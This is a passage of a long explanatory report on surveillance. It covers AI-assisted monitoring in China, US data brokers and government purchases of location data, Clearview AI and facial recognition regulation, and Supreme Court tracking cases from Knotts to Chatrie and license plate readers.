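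In the same analysis, places with more of both cameras and facial recognition had less unrest only when conditions clearly favoured protest. When the weather was average, they had more unrest, presumably because troubled places buy more of both. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The evidence on police jobs may matter more for a state limited by labour. Police forces hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The Stasi could expand its surveillance only by recruiting more people.

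### Language models

Language models can analyze what people write for their opinions of the government, which facial recognition cannot detect even when it identifies someone in a crowd. Since 2025 there has been evidence that Chinese officials want to use language models this way. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 Chinese texts, apparently for training a model to flag sensitive material. The texts included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, so the system was meant to flag ordinary grievances as well as organized dissent.

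OpenAI has found similar projects among its users. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help write code for a tool that monitored social media for anti-China protests in Western countries. That October it reported that another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, had asked for help planning a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people using travel bookings and police records. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that Chinese researchers were developing models to monitor public opinion in minority languages, including Uyghur and Tibetan. Such models would remove a practical protection, because few police officers have been able to read those languages.

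In February 2026 OpenAI described an account connected with Chinese law enforcement whose user had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to intimidate critics abroad. The campaign used AI but also employed hundreds of people. Cases like this show what officials were trying to build but not how well it worked. They are a skewed sample, because OpenAI can see only its own customers. A police force running a Chinese model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

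### Unreliable data and inflated claims

Poor data weakens these systems but does not necessarily protect anyone. When someone's identity card dropped out of the Xinjiang platform's records, the app sent an official to find out why. The possible answers included criminal detention and "political education", which suggests that the platform's records did not always show whom the government had locked up. Police accused one woman of lying when she said she had had her phone number for 11 years, because they believed it was seven. Two days after she got a new SIM card under her son's name, the authorities detained them both.

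Local officials also had reasons to report more suspects than they found. The app scored their performance, and those who seemed not committed enough, especially officials from ethnic minorities, risked being detained. The number of people flagged therefore partly reflects officials' fear or ambition. Stasi officers were also under pressure from above, so a county with many informants did not necessarily have many dissidents.

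Companies and governments exaggerate what their systems can do, and critics sometimes repeat the claims. Chinese authorities said they were targeting terrorists "with precision", yet most of the behaviour that the Xinjiang app flagged had no clear connection to terrorism. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes Chinese cameras that can detect even littering and robots that fire nets at suspects, but these descriptions do not show how often the police use them or how often they fail. The Xinjiang app contained code from the facial-recognition company Face++ for logging officials in. Human Rights Watch later confirmed that the code did not work, and the company denied any connection with the platform.

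## Companies that collect and sell personal data, 1970 to 2026

American agencies can buy much of their data on people, whereas the Stasi recruited its own informants and the police in Xinjiang collect most of their own data. The agencies can buy it because companies in the United States have compiled files on ordinary people for more than a century. By the 1960s the Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, now called Equifax, had files on tens of millions of Americans. Insurers and employers wanted to know about people's character as well as their debts, so the company's inspectors asked neighbours about drinking, housekeeping and love affairs. People who lost job offers over these reports often never learned that the reports existed. Representative Gallagher, who was then fighting the national data center, held hearings on credit bureaus in 1968, and Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin introduced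 a bill to regulate them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to dispute their credit files and to learn the substance of them, apart from medical information. A credit bureau that received a dispute had to recheck the disputed information and delete whatever it could not confirm. Bureaus also had to drop most unfavourable information after seven years. They could supply a report only for a listed purpose, such as a decision about credit, insurance or a job, and a lender or employer who turned someone down because of a report had to name the bureau. The right to dispute a file still matters, because in a study published in 2013 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, one participant in five found an error that a bureau then corrected.

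The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies only to reports that help someone decide whether a person gets credit, insurance, work or something similar. A data broker, a company that compiles personal data from many sources and sells it, can sell the same facts to advertisers and argue that the Act does not cover the sale. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many brokers as credit bureaus, but withdrew the proposal five months later.

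### From a phone app to a government database

Phones supply brokers with location data in two main ways. First, an app that needs the user's location, such as a weather app, may include another company's software that sends the location to that company too. Second, when an app has ad space to fill, it sends an exchange the phone's advertising identifier, the app's name and often the phone's location. The exchange passes these details to many potential advertisers, who bid for the space in a fraction of a second. The losing bidders also receive the data, and some keep it. Websites send browsing records into the same kind of auction.

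A broker then combines the records that share an identifier and adds public records, purchase histories and data from other brokers. Even without a name, a phone's records are easy to connect with a person if the phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office. ODNI (2022), a report that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, cites a test by the *New York Times*. Reporters obtained 50 billion location records from 12 million phones and began identifying the owners within minutes. They followed President Trump's movements through a Secret Service agent's phone.

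Police need a warrant to demand a phone's location history from a telephone company. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 also bars telephone and internet companies from selling customers' sensitive data to the government. But the law does not mention data brokers, which barely existed in 1986, so a company can sell the data to a broker, which can sell it to a government agency. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) compares this to laundering. Buying the data is also cheap, because advertisers have already paid for its collection.

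The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, described its own purchases of phone location data in a memo to Senator Ron Wyden dated 15 January 2021. It paid another agency to buy the data, which came from phones around the world. The data arrived without labels showing which phones were in the United States, so the DIA moved the American records into a separate database. Staff could search that database only with approval from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders, who had given it five times in two and a half years.

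That rule does limit inference, apparently strictly, but the DIA wrote it and could change it. The agency also told Wyden that it did not read the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on phone locations as requiring a warrant to buy data. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the memo relied on the Court's statement that it was not ruling on business records that reveal location only incidentally. The advisers took no position on whether the DIA was right, but set out arguments that might support it, including the third-party doctrine and the argument that a company that owns data can consent to sell it, regardless of what the people it describes want.

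Other agencies have bought similar data with less explanation. The FBI's director told the Senate in March 2023 that the bureau had stopped buying location data drawn from advertising. Three years later, the FBI told the Senate that it was buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court brief by the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT, cites a report that Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to buy a tool that tracks hundreds of millions of phones every day.

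The advisers found that the intelligence agencies did not know what data they had bought. Earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed, so the advisers' first recommendation was to catalogue the purchases. They also argued that data can be harmful even when anyone can buy it. They wrote that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people to carry" tracking devices, but that smartphones had produced the same result without its involvement.

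The government declassified the report in June 2023 and adopted common rules for the intelligence agencies in May 2024. In September 2026 it published its first statistics on the agencies' data purchases. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that federal law enforcement has published nothing comparable. The intelligence agencies have found more data on sale than they can manage, and The Intercept (2025) reported that they were planning a single portal to give all of them access to it.

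### Regulators and the sellers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, before they use personal data. Companies must also state their purpose, and people can demand a copy of their data or ask for its deletion. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue. In 2021 Norway, which applies the same rules, fined the gay dating app Grindr 65 million kroner, about €6.5 million, for passing users' locations and other details to advertisers without valid consent. That same year, a Catholic publication in the United States used commercially available Grindr data to expose a priest's use of the app.

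Europe's privacy rules have not ended the sale of personal data there. According to a letter from Sen. Wyden's office, an American broker gave journalists a free sample of 3 billion location records from 11 million devices in 2024. The journalists found 12,313 devices that had apparently spent time at or near military sites in Germany, and they used the data to trace the movements of American personnel from their bases. The GDPR also leaves national security to the member states, whose intelligence services buy data too. The think tank interface has urged oversight bodies to regularly examine what these services use the data for.

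In the best-known misuse of commercial data, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan paid about 270,000 people in 2014 to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on as many as 87 million people. Much of it went to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that later worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and accepted assurances that Cambridge Analytica had deleted the data.

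In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, told the *Observer* and the *New York Times* what had happened, and the firm closed within two months. Britain fined Facebook £500,000, the most its law then allowed. In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but Facebook had broken the terms of a 2012 settlement. Facebook had stopped letting apps collect friends' data in this way four years before the FTC fine. The British regulator later found that Cambridge Analytica's methods were mostly standard and that some of the firm's staff doubted its predictions.

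The FTC has also acted against brokers that sell location data. In January 2024 it ordered X-Mode, which had sold data to military contractors, to stop selling records of visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches. The FTC objected that people had not given informed consent to such sales. That month Senator Wyden asked the intelligence agencies to purge any purchased data that did not meet the FTC's standard. In December 2024 the FTC restricted another broker, Gravy Analytics, and its subsidiary Venntel, but the order made exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Because Venntel mainly sold to government agencies, those exceptions allowed some of the most consequential sales to continue.

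Telephone companies have fewer defenses, because they have a specific duty to protect customers' data. The Federal Communications Commission fined AT&T and Verizon a combined $104 million in 2024 for selling access to customers' locations. The companies challenged the commission's power to fine them and lost 8–1 in the Supreme Court in June 2026, Techdirt reports.

Illinois lets individuals enforce its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of the shape of a face, and forbids them to sell this data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people don't need to show any further harm, as they do under the federal Privacy Act. Facebook paid $650 million to settle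 a claim over software that suggested names for faces in photographs. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's face templates.

The law has been powerful partly because repeated scans of the same person could each give rise to a claim. A fast-food chain that scanned employees' fingers at every shift estimated that it could owe $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery of damages. The law exempts state and local agencies and the contractors working for them.

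### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, copied billions of photographs from Facebook, YouTube, news sites and other public pages. Its software turns each face into numbers that describe its features. When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the software finds the faces with the most similar numbers and returns those photographs with links to the pages they came from. Anyone could already view those pages, but nobody could search the internet by face, which made a stranger in the street hard to identify. Clearview removed that protection by giving its customers a way to search by face.

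The public learned of Clearview in January 2020, when the reporter Kashmir Hill described it in the *New York Times*. It had about three billion images at the time, and more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had used it, many without telling the public. Large websites demanded that it stop copying their pictures. Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, while the country's privacy commissioners were investigating it. In February 2021, the commissioners found that it had broken the law.

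European regulators imposed large fines on Clearview with little visible effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million for failing to comply, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the EU, which makes the fines hard to collect. Britain's £7.5 million fine has been in dispute since 2022. A tribunal overturned it because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, and a higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025. A year later, Clearview was arguing that its product does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

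The Illinois law achieved more. To settle a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed in May 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States, and not to sell to police in Illinois for five years. A separate class action covered everyone whose face might be in the database. Because Clearview could not afford a large payment, the settlement that a judge approved in March 2025 gave class members a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time, so they will receive more if the company prospers.

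Clearview could still sell to its main market, the police outside Illinois. Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* reports that Nashville's airport police have used Clearview since May 2020, four months after the company's exposure. The federal Bureau of Indian Affairs was using it months before publishing a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations (Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). In February 2026 the Border Patrol gained access to the database, which by then held more than 60 billion images, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI’s Warrantless Wiretap Access*. The database had grown twentyfold over six years, despite regulators' attempts to stop it.

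Clearview and its police customers say the software finds leads that officers must then confirm, and it has helped identify abused children whom investigators could not otherwise trace. But officers do not always confirm the match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years linked to facial recognition from various suppliers. Robert Williams, one of the first men wrongly arrested, sued Detroit, and in a 2024 settlement the city's police agreed not to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone.

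A face search could soon return research on a person's background and associates as well as photographs. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a Clearview prototype that, after finding a match, would use AI to automate this research, which investigators used to do by hand.

### Bans, exceptions and cameras in the street

San Francisco banned its police and other departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and about twenty American cities and counties followed. Support for the bans fell in some places as crime rose. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after murders had risen sharply. Virginia prohibited most local police use in 2021 and replaced the ban with rules a year later. A city can also bind only its own employees, and the *Washington Post* found in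 2024 that San Francisco officers had got around the ban by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview did. It also bars police from using biometrics to identify people in public places in real time, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law permitting these uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one, in urgent cases within 24 hours. The rules are looser for searches of recorded video, and the Act does not apply to national security.

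British police use live facial recognition, which the EU restricts. A camera on a van or lamp post scans passing faces, software compares them with a watchlist, and officers stop anyone who seems to match. London's police first tried it in 2016. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, because individual officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The authorities could comply by writing clearer rules, as they could after the *Malone* judgment on telephone tapping, and the police kept using the technology.

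Parliament has never passed a law specifically on facial recognition. The government held a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, and on 4 November announced a statute, a code of practice and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. By then it had spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, while crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before. Without a comparison with similar areas, we can't tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

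Civil-liberties groups call the scanning of every passing face "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Britain's biometrics commissioner backs the new facial recognition framework but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The technology has also moved beyond the police. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes plans to use live cameras for administrative immigration enforcement. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in immigration records could lead officers to stop the wrong people.

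### Whether agencies should be allowed to buy

Intelligence agencies argue that they would be at a serious disadvantage without commercial data, because foreign governments can buy it too. Buying data can also replace riskier and more expensive secret methods. The advisers' report includes several examples. The National Security Agency used commercial records to find 49 more internet addresses connected with a hacking tool. Homeland Security analysts used a database of academic publications to identify foreign researchers with undisclosed ties to their countries' militaries, and a commercial identity database to avoid confusing one person with another. Phone location data can also help agencies obey the law by showing that a foreign target has entered the United States, where different rules apply.

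Most of these examples strongly support buying publications, company records and technical data, but they have little bearing on buying records of the movements of millions of Americans. The ODNI advisers asked the agencies to publish more examples, and some of the most persuasive may still be secret. The agencies have a better argument that a ban on government purchases would leave the data on sale to everyone else. But unlike a company, the government can use the data to arrest people.

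The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Wyden and other senators introduced in 2021, would have stopped agencies from buying records that they need a court order to demand. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Biden administration opposed it, partly because foreign adversaries could still buy the data, and the Senate never voted on it. That same month Congress prohibited brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. This law weakens the argument about adversaries, although a foreign service can still buy the data through a front company.

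Wyden, two Republicans and another Democrat tried again on 12 March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). According to Rep. Lofgren's office, the bill would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers and require a warrant to search intercepted messages. Its sponsors attached these reforms to the renewal of Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, because they expected Congress to renew that law before it expired. Congress instead let Section 702 lapse on 12 June without passing the bill. Surveillance under existing court approvals can continue until March 2027, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) explains, so the missed deadline put little immediate pressure on either side.

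In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases. Its law applies only to state and local agencies, so the FBI can still buy the locations of phones in Montana.

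## Tracking people in public, 1983 to 2026

Police can learn where someone goes by following them, without buying phone records. In the United States, an officer who tails a car on a public road needs no warrant, since anyone else on the road can see the car. Tailing takes many officers, so police could do it to only a few people. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court first considered whether the same rule applied when police used a device to help them follow someone. Its most recent answer came in *Chatrie v. United States*, on 29 June 2026.

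### A drum of chloroform and a warm house

The *Knotts* case began when 3M told Minnesota narcotics officers that a former employee had been stealing chemicals that could be used to make drugs. The officers found that he was now buying similar chemicals from a supplier in Minneapolis. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform and let him buy it. They followed the drum into Wisconsin by sight and by radio, but lost both the car and the signal when the driver took evasive action. About an hour later, officers in a helicopter found the signal again at a cabin occupied by a man named Knotts. They watched the cabin on and off for three days, got a search warrant and found a drug laboratory.

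The Court held that tracking the drum was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows everyone where the car is going and a police car could have followed it all the way. The Court admitted that these officers would not have found the cabin by sight alone, but it allowed them to use technology to add to what they could see. Knotts warned that the police could then watch any citizen around the clock without a judge knowing. The Court replied that if such "dragnet-type" practices ever occurred, there would be "time enough then" to consider whether other principles applied. In 1984 it ruled that police need a warrant to monitor a beeper inside a private home.

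The home was also at issue in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street, looking for heat from the lamps that marijuana growers use. The imager showed only warm patches on the outside of the building. The Court still called this a search, because it wanted to preserve the privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. It compared the agents to an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug, which is also a search. But the ruling covered only devices that the public does not generally use, so its protection could shrink as a technology spreads, and it did not protect people outside their homes.

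### Twenty-eight days on a Jeep

The FBI suspected Antoine Jones, who ran a nightclub in Washington, of dealing cocaine. Agents obtained a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the Jeep he drove. The warrant covered Washington, but the agents installed the device in Maryland, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. The agents recorded the Jeep's movements for 28 days, and Jones received a life sentence.

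In *US v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held unanimously that agents had conducted a search by attaching a GPS device to Jones's car and tracking it, but the Justices disagreed about why. Five reasoned that the agents had physically intruded on his property by attaching the device. That reasoning could not protect someone the police tracked through a phone, because they would not have to touch anything.

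Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four Justices, argued that before computers, watching a car constantly for four weeks would have needed a large team with several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. The police would have paid for that only in an unusually important case, so people reasonably expected that it would not happen to them. GPS undermined that expectation by making such tracking cheap. Alito thought brief tracking was acceptable and that the police had "surely" crossed the line before the fourth week, but he did not say where the line was.

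Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found Alito's view hard to reconcile with earlier cases, under which the FBI could apparently have legally used a large team of agents to follow the suspect. Alito had also suggested that longer tracking might be acceptable for extraordinary crimes. Scalia asked how judges should then treat two days of tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics, or six months of tracking a suspected terrorist.

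Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so that view had five votes as well. Her opinion relies on the *mosaic* idea, that many harmless observations can together amount to a search. Suppose police see a car outside a cancer clinic one Tuesday. The driver could be a patient, a nurse or someone delivering flowers. If the car is there every third Tuesday for four months and stays at home for two days after each visit, the driver is probably having chemotherapy. The police would have inferred something private from observations that were each public. The mosaic idea limits this kind of inference, whereas the rule in *Knotts* depends only on how the police collect each fact. Sotomayor added that cheap, secret tracking avoids two ordinary checks on the police, "limited police resources and community hostility".

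The mosaic idea is hard to apply because the police need to know in advance when to ask for a warrant. If no single observation is a search, the search must begin somewhere in the series, and an officer partway through cannot tell where. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Bankston and Soltani quote, also objects to basing the law on how much surveillance people think is likely, since very few people know what the police do.

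After the ruling, the FBI immediately had to get warrants for about 3,000 GPS devices or switch them off. Following that many suspects covertly would have taken 15,000 agents by Bankston and Soltani's count, but the bureau had only 13,785.

### Putting a price on pursuit

Alito had based his argument on cost but given no figures. In 2014, Bankston and Soltani estimated the costs using an FBI agent's pay and benefits of $50 an hour, an equipment company's service fees and the prices phone companies charged the police in 2009. These are some of their estimates for tracking one person for 28 days.

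| Method | What it requires | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert car pursuit | Five agents in five cars, to cover every direction the suspect might take | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| Beeper | Two agents in one car, plus fitting and removing the device | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| Phone, through T-Mobile | $100 a day | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| GPS device | Four hours of agents' time and a $40 monthly fee | $240 | $0.36 |
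| Phone, through Sprint | $30 a month | $30 | $0.04 |

Following someone covertly cost about 6,000 times as much as using Sprint's tracking service, but 66 times as much as using T-Mobile's. Using a beeper saved much less, because agents still had to follow it by car.

As a rule of thumb, Bankston and Soltani propose that using a new technique should count as a search if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. This fits the Court's decisions. The Court allowed police to follow a beeper without a warrant, and covert pursuit cost only about two and a half times as much. But following a beeper for four weeks cost nearly 300 times as much as GPS tracking.

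One legal objection comes from *Knotts*, where the Court wrote that it had "never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality". Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome ordinary gains in efficiency and object only to sudden, radical increases in police power. They concede that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

The test has other problems when applied to Bankston and Soltani's own numbers. GPS tracking has a fixed cost of $240, so it becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper only after about 21 hours, and the test would not protect a suspect whom police tracked for one working day. The test could also miss a gradual fall in cost. If each of two successive devices costs an eighth as much as the one before, neither step meets the test, although the cost has fallen 64-fold. Bankston and Soltani avoid this by grouping technologies into generations and comparing each generation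 with the last, but then a judge has to decide where a generation begins.

The test can also miss surveillance that is intrusive but labour-intensive. Police can track a phone with a device that imitates a cell tower and also picks up other phones nearby. This takes two agents in a car, so it costs about as much as tracking with a beeper and would pass the test. Bankston and Soltani say that cost need not be the only factor, and cost works better as evidence that an old protection has gone than as a rule for deciding cases.

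### Phone records and photographs from the air

The Supreme Court considered the low cost of surveillance again in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), but it set no numerical threshold. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone records with a court order that did not require probable cause. The records showed which cell towers his phone had connected to. One company's records covered 127 days and gave his location an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

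The Court ruled by five votes to four that the police had conducted a search. It stressed that people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Agents must choose whom to follow before they attach a GPS device, but phone companies had already recorded the locations of all their customers, so the police could trace the past movements of anyone they came to suspect. The Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to these records, because phones create them automatically and few people can manage without a phone. It described the decision as narrow, holding that obtaining seven days of records was a search and leaving open whether obtaining fewer would be.

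A federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to the surveillance of a whole city in June 2021. Aircraft flown for the Baltimore police had photographed most of the city during daylight, so that analysts could follow people and cars to and from crime scenes. Each person appeared only as a dot, but a dot that leaves a house in the morning and returns in the evening probably belongs to someone who lives there. The police argued that a dot identified nobody, but the court held, by eight votes to seven, that the program was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court focused on the volume and detail of the data. The city had already abandoned the program, so the ruling's main effect was to discourage other cities from starting similar ones.

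### Everyone near the credit union

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but video appeared to show the robber talking on a phone. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to identify the phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google could comply because more than 500 million people had turned on its Location History service. The service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

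Google first gave the police anonymous records of 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those beyond the 150-metre radius. Some of the nine had travelled to or from homes, a school and a hospital. The police then chose three users, including Okello Chatrie, and received their names. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that the officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

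The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that obtaining this data was a search. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that two hours can reveal who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. More fundamentally, the Constitution applies even before the police have learned a great deal. In the 1967 telephone booth case, the FBI had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. A short request also does little to limit the police if they can pick any two hours from a record of everything. Kagan asked how a time limit would work in practice, and whether police allowed six hours of data without a warrant could request the morning and then, half an hour later, the afternoon.

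Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated Location History as Chatrie's property, a kind of diary that Google kept for him. He asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two is a search when an officer could tail the same person for as long. The majority answered partly that phones go indoors, where an officer on the road cannot see. Another difference is that an officer has to be there at the time. Nobody could have tailed Chatrie on the day of the robbery, because nobody suspected him yet.

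The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie's lawyers compare it to a general warrant because it covered everyone in the area and let officers choose whose data to examine more closely. Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the later steps were unconstitutional, and in 2024 another federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant. NC Criminal Law notes that nobody yet knows whether a valid geofence warrant is possible. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant later found defective.

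Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing Location History on users' own phones instead of its servers, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Alito, dissenting, complained that the Court had chosen an obsolete practice to rule on. When the Court called the practice a search, ten years after the first warrant, Google's storage change had already ended the most productive form of it.

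The ruling still matters, because Google could reverse its decision and many other companies store locations. Police have sent geofence warrants to Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber, although Google is the only company known to have supplied data in response. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose app may collect a customer's precise location. But *Chatrie* concerned data the police demanded, so it doesn't settle whether they need a warrant to buy the same data from a broker.

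Alito also asked why location should have more protection than bank records, shopping histories or internet searches, which can reveal as much. The majority gave no clear answer. Investigators already search other databases for unknown suspects. In September 2025, for example, federal authorities obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user who had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from *Star Trek*, a question the suspect had mentioned to an undercover investigator.

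### License plate readers

Drivers have to display a license plate even if they leave their phones at home. An automated license plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts each plate into text and stores it with the time and place. Thousands of police departments use cameras from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that is the best-known American supplier. A department can let others search its camera records and search theirs in return. A town that pays for ten cameras may gain access to records from tens of thousands, and officers in distant states can look up its residents.

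Police say the cameras help them recover stolen cars and find abducted children. In December 2025, the cameras helped investigators trace the car of the man who shot students at Brown University in Rhode Island. Flock has claimed that it helps solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, but its own employees worked on the study behind that figure, and police might have solved some of those cases without the cameras.

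Mistakes can be dangerous, because officers may treat an alert as proof. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four girls at gunpoint after a plate reader, not one of Flock's, matched their car's number to that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city later paid $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

Officers have also misused accurate data. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock's cameras more than 200 times to track a former girlfriend and her new partner. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus. Local officers have also run searches on behalf of federal immigration agents, sometimes in states that restrict such help. Flock's system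 logs each search and the reason the officer typed, and reporters have used these logs to uncover some of this misuse, but only after the fact.

The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that federal courts had generally rejected challenges to these cameras. Some judges reasoned that a plate is in plain view, as in *Knotts*, and others that the databases reveal less than Carpenter's phone records. But one judge warned that such surveillance could become too intrusive at some point, and asked when that would be.

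*Chatrie* weakens only one of these arguments. If two hours of phone data can be a search, the police cannot defend a plate database merely by pointing out that it contains few sightings of each driver. They can still argue that the cameras see only public roads, which was one of the majority's reasons for distinguishing *Knotts*. The mosaic idea would favour the driver, because a camera outside a mosque or a clinic can reveal a habit without seeing inside.

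Newer software can find a vehicle without its plate number. Flock's customers can search for a description such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law review article, describes police control rooms where software labels the people, vehicles and objects in video from across a city. An analyst can search for every man carrying an umbrella, then trace one of them back from camera to camera. Chicago has more than 32,000 linked cameras. Having one person watch each camera day and night would take about 134,000 people working 40 hours a week, so before such software, most of the footage was useful only to someone who already knew where to look.

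The article argues that this software conducts a search in the constitutional sense, because it compares everything in view with stored patterns, which a passing officer does not do. Courts need not accept that argument, and the article favours having legislatures set the rules. It found no federal, state or local law governing the control rooms. The software also makes mistakes, especially about behaviour, since a hug can look like an assault.

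Local governments have moved faster than the courts. Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, ended their use of Flock's cameras in 2025, and Santa Cruz, California, voted to do so in January 2026. When a town removes its cameras, its residents still pass neighbouring towns' cameras.

*Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (Ludwig, 2026) describes two bills in Congress that would restrict the use of plate readers or their data. The Ban Flock Act, which Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced on 2 October, would bar federal agencies from using plate readers or their data and let people sue the federal government over violations. It would exempt toll cameras, and Congress could later permit specific uses with privacy limits, such as deleting the data after 48 hours. A Republican bill would let federal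 agencies keep using plate readers but restrict how police use the data.

The Ban Flock Act would withhold certain federal grants, including some for transport, housing and health, from states and cities that do not prohibit the cameras. It would not directly forbid local police to use them, so a city willing to give up the money could keep its cameras.

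## Secret bulk collection and the Snowden leak, 2001 to 2020

Residents can press a town to remove its license plate cameras because they know the cameras are there. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government started two efforts to find terrorists by searching data on huge numbers of people. The government announced one in 2002, and Congress cut off its funding the next year. The government kept the other secret, and part of that effort collected the telephone records of most Americans until 2015.

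### Total Information Awareness

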